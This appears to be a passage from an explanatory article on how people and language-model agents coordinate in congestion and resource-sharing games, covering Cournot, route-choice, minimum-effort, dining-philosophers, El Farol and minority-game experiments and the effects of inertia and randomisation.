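Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002), in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, tested Theocharis's prediction with groups of four students who acted as firms for 40 periods. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. In equilibrium, each firm makes 19.8 units, for a total of 79.2. Unlike the drivers, the students knew how prices and costs worked. An on-screen calculator could show them the most profitable reply to any output by their rivals, and they used it in about two periods out of three.

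Under simultaneous best responses, all four firms would have ended up alternating between producing nothing and producing the monopoly output of 49.5 each. In six groups, firms could change their output in every period. In another six, each firm had a 1/3 chance in each period of having to repeat its last output. This inertia is equivalent to an activation probability of 2/3, at which best responses converge.

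Both treatments ended up close to the equilibrium. Over the last 20 periods, total output averaged 84.0 without imposed inertia and 82.6 with it, and the difference is not statistically significant. Fluctuations were about 40% smaller in the second half of the experiment than in the first in both treatments. They were slightly, but not significantly, larger with imposed inertia.

Only about 5% of the students' decisions went all the way to the best response. About half went less than 80% of the way or left output unchanged, and roughly a quarter went in the wrong direction. Huck and colleagues found that a mixture of best responses and imitation of the other firms' average output described the decisions fairly well. Without imposed inertia, a firm typically moved 43% of the distance to its best response plus 32% of the distance to the others' average.

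Imitation of this kind leaves total output unchanged, because firms below the average raise their output by as much in total as firms above it cut theirs. Total output therefore changes as if each firm moved only 43% of the way to its best response, well below the 80% at which four firms stop converging. The gap between total output and its resting point is multiplied each period by 1 − 2.5 × 0.43, or about −0.07, so it almost disappears in one step.

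The correlation between total output in consecutive periods helps distinguish the possible explanations. In fictitious play, firms respond to their rivals' average past output.

| Behaviour | Correlation without imposed inertia | Correlation with imposed inertia |
|---|---|---|
| Best responses to the last period | None, since the swings grow | −0.67 |
| Fictitious play, in later periods | Near 0 | Near 0.33 |
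| Copying the others' average | 1 | 1 |
| Observed | −0.04 | 0.39 |

Fictitious play fits these group figures well but predicts individual decisions badly. Almost half of the students' adjustments went in the opposite direction from what it prescribes. In simulations, fictitious play came within 1% of the equilibrium in 4 to 12 periods. The mixture of best response and imitation took about 6.5 periods, and best responses with inertia took about 26.

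People do not stabilise every market that is unstable in theory. Huck and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Cox and Walker (1998), in which pairs of firms converged to an equilibrium that was stable under best responses but almost never came near an unstable one. They also cite an experiment by Rassenti and colleagues (2000) on markets of five firms with different costs, where total output converged but individual firms' outputs did not.

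What people can observe also affects how they learn. In *Information and Learning in Oligopoly* (2013), participants who looked at each rival's output tended to imitate the most successful rival, which made markets more competitive.

### Groups that settle on the worst equilibrium

The drivers and firms stayed near an equilibrium. In the *minimum-effort games* of van Huyck and colleagues, large groups also approached an equilibrium, but it was the worst one. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7, but only 70 cents if everyone chose 1. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because extra effort is wasted unless the whole group makes it.

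According to Crawford's account of the experiments, groups of 14 to 16 people began with widely differing efforts, but within ten rounds 72% of the players had reached the lowest effort, 1. The same groups then played a version in which higher effort did not reduce a player's payoff, so choosing the highest effort, 7, carried no risk. In the first round 84% chose 7, and by the fifth 96% did so. When the groups returned to the original game, 84% of the players reached an effort of 1 within five rounds. The players evidently understood the payoffs, and the risk that someone else would choose a low effort kept them from choosing high efforts in the original game.

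Larger groups greatly increase this risk. Suppose that a player expects each of the others to choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 pays $1.30 if they all choose 7 and 10 cents otherwise, while choosing 1 always pays 70 cents. Choosing 7 is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that all the others choose 7. This requires 50% confidence in a single partner, but more than 95% confidence in each of 15 others who choose independently.

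Pairs did much better when the partners stayed together. In fixed pairs, 90% of the players reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When players got a new partner each round, their efforts drifted without a clear trend. Crawford attributes the success of fixed pairs partly to players choosing high efforts to influence their partner's later choices, which a best response to the last round does not account for.

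In minimum-effort games, as in the stag hunt, changing the update schedule helps little. The best response to the others' last choices is to match the lowest of them, so players using best responses can never raise the group's lowest effort above the second-lowest starting effort. Playing more rounds may help. Selten and colleagues cite an experiment by Berninghaus and Erhart (2001) in which games lasting 100 rounds ended at the best equilibrium instead of the worst.

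### Noise in working out payoffs

Players may be unsure what others will do partly because people work out payoffs imprecisely. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* (Frydman and Nunnari, 2021) studies a game where two players each choose whether to invest. Investing pays 63 if the other player also invests and 47 if not, while not investing pays a sure amount that changes from round to round. When this amount is between 47 and 63, it is an equilibrium for both players to invest and also for neither to invest, as in the stag hunt.

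Frydman and Nunnari propose that people estimate the value of each option with some error, even when they can see the numbers. A player then cannot know exactly how the other has judged the same numbers. The errors should be larger for people used to a wide range of amounts, since they cannot concentrate on a few common values.

To test this, the researchers randomly paired participants for 300 rounds. Some saw sure amounts from a wide range and others from a narrow one. When offered the same sure amount, participants accustomed to the wide range chose more randomly and coordinated less often. A model in which people calculate payoffs exactly and err only when choosing would not predict this difference.

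In a second experiment, participants played against a computer whose fixed strategy they knew, so they had no strategic uncertainty. They still made similar errors. From these errors, Frydman and Nunnari estimate that imprecise calculation accounts for roughly half of the randomness in the first experiment, and they attribute the rest to other sources of uncertainty about the opponent.

This noise made it harder for the investors to coordinate, but it could help identical drivers who all see the same travel times. If they judge the times slightly differently, some will switch roads and others will stay, as if each had chosen at random.

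### Inertia as an activation probability

If inertia worked exactly like an activation probability, nobody would leave a road that was already their best choice, and play would stop at a pure equilibrium. About a quarter of the drivers in Bonn changed roads in each round. With p = 1/4, randomised best response would bring 18 drivers to the 12–6 split in about five rounds on average and keep them there. The Bonn drivers were still changing roads after 200 rounds. This may be partly because both roads have a travel time of 30 at this split, so drivers who did not know the formulas could not tell that switching would make their trip longer.

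In *Investigating day-to-day route choices based on multi-scenario laboratory experiments. Part I* (2023), Qi, Jia and colleagues measured how readily people switch roads. Their 312 students played eight versions of the road game, mostly in groups of 16, and saw the travel times on all roads after each round. The table covers a version in which, at equilibrium, 11 drivers take road 1, five take road 2, and the travel time on both roads is 54.

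| Travel time on own road in the last round | Road 1 drivers who switched | Road 2 drivers who switched |
|---|---|---|
| 30 slower than the other | 35% | 57% |
| 20 slower | 27% | 48% |
| 10 slower | 21% | 40% |
| 10 faster | 18% | 31% |
| 20 faster | 12% | 29% |
| 30 faster | 15% | 14% |

Many drivers stayed even when the other road had been much faster, as would happen if their activation probability were below one. But 12% to 31% left a road that had been faster, which a best responder would not do. Drivers also left road 2 more readily than road 1. Qi and colleagues suggest that drivers disliked road 2's more variable travel times.

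In the model that Qi and colleagues fit to such data, a fixed share p of the drivers on each road (the activation probability) reconsiders in every round and chooses a road at random, with higher odds for the faster one. With two identical roads, about 32% of drivers switched when the travel times were equal. If drivers who reconsider choose either road half the time in that case, about 64% must have reconsidered. A large crowd that made full best responses at p = 0.64 would still swing between the roads, with about 74% of users on the fuller one. Much of the damping must therefore come from drivers who reconsider but respond only weakly to the difference in travel times.

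On average, this weak response corrects almost all of an imbalance in one round. If ten of the 16 drivers are on one of the identical roads, the fitted switching rates imply that about 3.7 of them leave and 1.6 of the other six join, for an expected split of 7.9 to 8.1. Independent random choices at these rates would still produce a standard deviation of about 1.9 drivers, close to the 1.8 in the experiment. The fluctuations can therefore persist although the average response is well damped, because people keep switching even when the roads are balanced.

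Explanations other than inertia also fit this behaviour. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may stay on a slow road because they expect others to leave it. Noussair and Qiao report that models in which people rely on a small sample of past rounds reproduce much of the switching between roads. Someone relying on such a sample may stay after a bad round because the road did well in the rounds they remember. The simulated drivers in the Bonn study had no built-in inertia and favoured whatever had earned them most, and they changed roads about as often as real drivers.

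Observations outside the laboratory leave the same ambiguity. In the real-world experiment in *Analysis of Inertial Choice Behaviour based Expected and Experienced Savings* (2015), roughly half of all route choices were inertial, and drivers often ignored time savings of up to about a minute, or 11% of the trip. *Day to day route choice modeling incorporating inertial behavior* argues that observed choices alone cannot show whether drivers are following habit, settling for a good enough route, or misjudging travel times.

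The market experiment is a more direct test because Huck and colleagues varied inertia itself. Adding it made no noticeable difference, probably because firms that were free to adjust already moved only part of the way. This shows that people do not need an imposed activation probability to avoid growing swings in such a market, but not why they adjust so cautiously. A computer opponent like the one Frydman and Nunnari used could help separate the explanations in the road experiments too. If drivers know exactly how the traffic will respond, any who stay on a slow road must have a reason other than the hope that others will leave.

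## Language-model agents contending for shared resources

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. Developers turn one into an *agent* by repeatedly sending it a description of its situation and carrying out the action in its reply. Agents in a system often run on the same model, so they may react alike to the same situation, as the identical users of two servers do. The people in the road experiments, by contrast, differed enough to keep traffic near balance.

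In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of a small GPT model choose between two identical roads. A trip takes 60 minutes if the agents split evenly and 100 minutes if they all choose the same road. The agents chose simultaneously for 60 rounds, and each saw only its own choices and travel times from the last five rounds. In a typical run, 99% of them switched roads in every round and the average trip took 96 minutes. If each agent had chosen by an independent coin toss, trips would have averaged 60.8 minutes.

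The average trip fell to 64 minutes when a daily message named the road that had been emptier. When the message added that many drivers were expected to switch to that road, the average rose to 95 minutes, because about 96% of the agents now stayed on the other road. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, any of the 47 could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 by moving alone. The agents mostly cited other drivers switching as their reason. Two users fail in the same way when each expects the other to leave server A and so neither does.

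Warning only some agents worked better. In groups of 20, warning five while the rest saw the travel times on both roads reduced the average trip from 71 minutes to 65, because the warned agents avoided the faster road as the others rushed to it. Claude and Gemini agents reacted to the warning in the same direction but did not get stuck on one road, and groups of 20 people stayed near balance. In a different task, where agents adjust their positions on a circle, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, found that GPT agents aligned when they read numerical summaries of the others' positions but not when they read histograms.

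### Five philosophers and five forks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) compare the two schedules directly in *DPBench*, using the *dining philosophers* problem, which dates back to Edsger Dijkstra in 1965. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, they reach a *deadlock*, in which no forks remain and everyone waits for a neighbour to give one up.

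In each step, an agent can grab its left or right fork, release what it holds, or wait. It sees only its own forks and meals. If two agents reach for the same fork, the one with the lower number gets it. An agent with both forks eats and then puts them down. Under the sequential schedule, the agents act in a fixed order. An episode lasts at most 30 steps.

The table shows how often each model reached a deadlock without any communication, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

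| Player | Episodes per schedule | Deadlocks, simultaneous | Deadlocks, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% (11–47) | 0% (0–16) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% (34–74) | 60% (39–78) |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% (48–86) | 25% (11–47) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% (74–97) | 0% (0–11) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% (59–88) | 0% (0–11) |
| Random legal actions | 30 | 13% (5–30) | 0% (0–11) |

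With so few episodes, the intervals are too wide to rank the models, and GPT-5.2 is not clearly different from random play. But taking turns clearly helped Gemini and Llama, and probably helped Grok.

Taking turns does not by itself rule out deadlock. If each of the five agents takes its left fork in turn, they still deadlock. Unlike in simultaneous play, though, the last agent can see that its right fork is taken and can hold back.

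Claude's failures under the sequential schedule had another cause. It waited in about 36% of its actions, compared with 11% for Gemini, and many episodes ended without progress, which Hasan and BusiReddyGari also count as deadlocks. Under their written rule, which is stricter, an episode is a deadlock if any philosopher misses a target number of meals. They cannot have applied this rule throughout, since GPT-5.2's groups ate only about 3.5 meals per sequential episode, fewer than one per philosopher, and they counted all 20 episodes as free of deadlock.

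The sequential schedule was also slower. Groups of GPT-5.2 agents ate 0.115 meals per step when they took turns and 0.446 when they acted simultaneously, even though a quarter of the simultaneous episodes ended in deadlock.

### What removed the deadlocks

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then kept the simultaneous schedule and the model that failed most often, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and changed one thing at a time.

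| Change | Deadlocks | Meals per step, whole group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% (74–97) | 0.15 |
| One round of messages before each step | 87% (70–95) | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% (0–16) | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% (1–24) | 0.53 |
| Memory of the last three steps | 85% (64–95) | 0.15 |
| Prompt to predict what neighbours will do | 5% (1–24) | 0.59 |
| Prompt to wait sometimes before grabbing | 0% (0–16) | 0.28 |
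| Prompt that sets the order of grabbing | 0% (0–16) | 0.73 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10% (4–26) | 1.11 |

One round of messages probably fails for the same reason as simultaneous best responses. All the agents announce their plans at once, then all react to them at once. Three rounds give the agents time to settle on different roles, but require four to five times as many calls to the model.

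The ordering prompt tells even-numbered philosophers to take their right fork first and odd-numbered ones their left. Two neighbours then reach for the same fork first, and the one who misses it waits without a fork. That leaves five forks for the other four philosophers, so at least one can get two and eat. All 20 episodes produced exactly 22 meals, but these were unevenly distributed. Like the convention "User 1 takes A", the prompt requires the agents to have numbers.

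The waiting prompt is the closest of these changes to randomised best response. It tells every agent to sometimes wait one or two turns before grabbing, especially early on. No deadlocks occurred in 20 episodes, but the agents ate fewer meals than under any other change that eliminated deadlock. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute the low number of meals to an asymmetric rule that makes one philosopher eat less often, but the prompt they print gives every agent the same instruction, so the waiting itself is a likelier cause.

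The prompt to predict neighbours' actions helped the philosophers, while the warning about other drivers made results worse on the roads. The philosophers' prompt also suggested waiting if everyone was likely to grab at once, and an agent that waits can still eat later. A driver has only two roads to choose from, so agents that make the same prediction all choose the same road.

Larger groups deadlocked less often because a deadlock requires every agent to hold exactly one fork at the same time. Llama's deadlock rate also fell, from 77% to 17%. If the copies always made the same choice, group size would not affect the rate, so either they sometimes choose differently or the mention of ten philosophers in the prompt changes their behaviour.

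Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol determines the outcome, not the model's ability. Their evidence supports this well for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but they tried most of the changes only on that model.

### Agents that request too often

In Brian Arthur's *El Farol bar problem* (1994), people decide separately whether to visit a bar that is enjoyable only when it is not too crowded. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) uses the problem to model agents drawing on a limited supply of energy, bandwidth or computing power. In each round, N agents simultaneously decide whether to request one unit, and the system overloads if more than C of them do. An agent scores a point if it requests a unit and the system does not overload, or if it makes no request and the system overloads. Otherwise it loses a point. Agents know N and C and usually see the number of requests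 in the last five to ten rounds.

Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments with three or four agents, a capacity of one or two, and 30 to 100 rounds each. In their baseline, each agent requests independently with probability C/N, where C is the capacity and N the number of agents, so that expected demand equals capacity. With four agents and a capacity of two, each agent requests with probability 1/2, and three or more agents request, overloading the system, in about 31% of rounds. Smaller models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku overloaded the system in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 72.5%.

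Their explanation is that similar models read the same patterns into short histories. If the bar was empty twice, for example, they all expect it to be empty again, and all go. Suppose each agent requests with probability p and the choices of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of the total is then

$$Np(1-p)\,[1+(N-1)\rho].$$

With four agents and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair's choices, total demand has 2.5 times the variance it would have if the agents chose independently, so it exceeds capacity more often even if its average is right.

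Correlation cannot explain the whole result, because the larger models also requested too often on average. An overload requires at least three requests, so if demand averaged two, overloads could occur in at most two thirds of rounds. The larger models overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. Independent agents who each requested 74% of the time would overload it about as often.

Mori and Johnson's own measure of diversity also shows little correlation. In runs where three agents had the same personality prompt, it implies a typical correlation of about 0.06 to 0.14 in size. Mori and Johnson caution that the measure is not very informative when agents request in nearly every round. The prompts had a large effect, with cautious agents overloading the system in 25% of rounds and optimistic agents in 89%.

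The payoffs also encourage overloads. An agent facing three coin-tossers wins half the time by requesting and one eighth of the time by staying away, so it should always request. In the mixed equilibrium where all four agents use the same probability, each requests about 65% of the time and the system overloads in 57% of rounds. The smaller models therefore did about as well as independent selfish players would. Mori and Johnson present their baseline as a standard of safety, not of selfish play. They also acknowledge that their runs varied several factors at once, so model size may not explain the gap between larger and smaller models. But *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with simulated trading agents' choices becoming more correlated as the models became more capable.

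### Herding in the minority game

In the *minority game*, an odd number of players each choose side A or B, and those on the side with fewer players win. In *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026), 11 agents played the game, some running Gemini 3.1 Pro and the others the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Every agent saw the winning sides and its own results from the last three rounds. Winners gained a point and losers lost one. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the averages below cover the last 50.

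| Agents running Pro | Runs | Average payoff, Pro | Average payoff, Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | – | −0.26 |
| 1 | 3 | −0.13 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 3 | −0.26 | −0.24 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.24 |
| 6 | 2 | −0.46 | −0.13 |
| 11 | 2 | −0.40 | – |

Payoffs are negative because the losers always outnumber the winners. Eleven players tossing coins would each lose about 0.25 per round, which is close to what Flash-Lite agents lost without any Pro agents. A single Pro agent did better than the others, but the difference was small compared with the variation between runs. The advantage vanished with two or three Pro agents, and when there were six, they did much worse than the Flash-Lite agents.

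In the mixed groups, the choices of different Pro agents had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.25, while those of Flash-Lite agents were almost uncorrelated. If six of the 11 agents always chose the same side, they would be the majority and lose. Chong and colleagues calculated the payoff difference expected if Pro agents all followed one rule (herding) or divided themselves between the sides as well as possible (sharing). With six Pro agents, the expected difference was −0.30 under herding and +0.36 under sharing, and the measured difference was −0.33. This does not show that Pro predicts the crowd well, because a shared rule that ignores the crowd would give −0.28.

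Chong and colleagues also tried to break the symmetry by giving each agent a private random number between 0 and 1, which it could use or ignore. The correlation fell from 0.24 to 0.01 with two Pro agents and from 0.25 to 0.09 with six, but hardly changed with three, and the advantage did not return. Pro's choices matched the simplest rule, choosing A if the number was below one half, only 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

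Even agents that used the number properly would need to know how often to randomise. Under the paper's formula for large populations, Pro agents would have to replace more than 26% of their choices with coin tosses if there were two of them, 56% if there were three and 86% if there were six. As with activation probabilities, the right amount of randomness depends on how many other agents react to the same signal.

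### Whether copies can toss separate coins

Randomised best response assumes that players draw independently. Suppose two users share a server and each moves with probability p, but their draws have correlation ρ. The chance that exactly one moves falls to 2p(1−p)(1−ρ), so the expected wait is

$$\frac{1}{2p(1-p)(1-\rho)}$$

rounds. At p = 0.5, this is two rounds for independent draws and 20 for a correlation of 0.9. If the draws are always identical, the users never separate.

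Copies of one model can come close to this. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, asked groups of four copies to decide separately whether to take part in an activity, with a target of one third participating. Each prompt also contained an irrelevant identifier, a long string of digits and letters. GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat the identifier as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each copy had its own random identifier, this worked about as well as independent draws. When all four had the same one, 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's were unanimous, compared with 19% and 22% expected from independent choices. The squared error from the target was 3.5 to 3.8 times as large as with independent choices, which corresponds to a correlation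 of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 between the copies' choices.

Different identifiers did not always help. Some common types of identifier begin with their creation time, so those made at the same moment start with the same digits. With these identifiers, more than 90% of the copies took part.

The researchers did not ask for random choices in their first prompts. When they added an instruction to take part with probability 1/3, independently of the others, 61% and 69% of groups with a shared identifier were still unanimous, compared with an expected 18% and 40%. An agent can therefore choose at the right rate over many decisions while its copies all make the same choice each time.

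Similarity between agents is a problem only when they need to act differently. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked people and 16 language models to name, for example, a city or a colour. When the goal was to match another player, copies of a model gave the same answer 72% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When the goal was to differ, copies still matched 27% of the time, compared with 8% for pairs of different models and 4% for people. Telling the models that they faced an exact copy lowered their match rate by only two percentage points. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, helped, but the models still did worse than people.

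Simultaneous choice may cause no coordination failure in games where identical players should all do the same thing. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, report that agents told to maximise only their immediate payoff played best responses and settled at the Nash equilibrium, both in a Cournot market and when bidding for shares of a network's capacity. Simultaneity also does not explain every failure. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), four copies of the same agent that could not see one another's requests drained a shared energy reserve, but the researchers attribute this to the agents giving too little weight to later rounds.

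Copies of the same model do sometimes manage to choose different actions. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told copies of 13 models that the other player was the same model, then had them play games once without communicating. Scores ran from −1 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, with 0 for the equilibrium benchmark. In games where the players must choose different actions, several small models scored below −0.5, but GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86. Two copies with identical prompts and independent draws cannot average above 0 in such a game, because they differ most often when both choose uniformly at random. Luna's copies must therefore have had some way to tell themselves apart, probably their labels as Player 1 and Player 2. If so, they relied on a convention based on numbers, like the philosophers' ordering rule.

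Independent draws can also come from outside the model. When Ezaki and colleagues gave each copy a private random number in the participation task, three models took part exactly when the number was below one third, in all 768 answers. The minority-game agents made little use of their numbers, perhaps because their prompt stated no target probability. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) reports that, in games that require random play, an external randomising device largely fixed the models' failure to carry out a given mix of actions but did not ensure that they chose the right mix.

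For randomised best response, ordinary software could therefore make a separate random draw for each agent in every round to decide whether that agent updates its choice. The system's designer would have to set the activation probability. None of these experiments tested this arrangement in a repeated congestion game.
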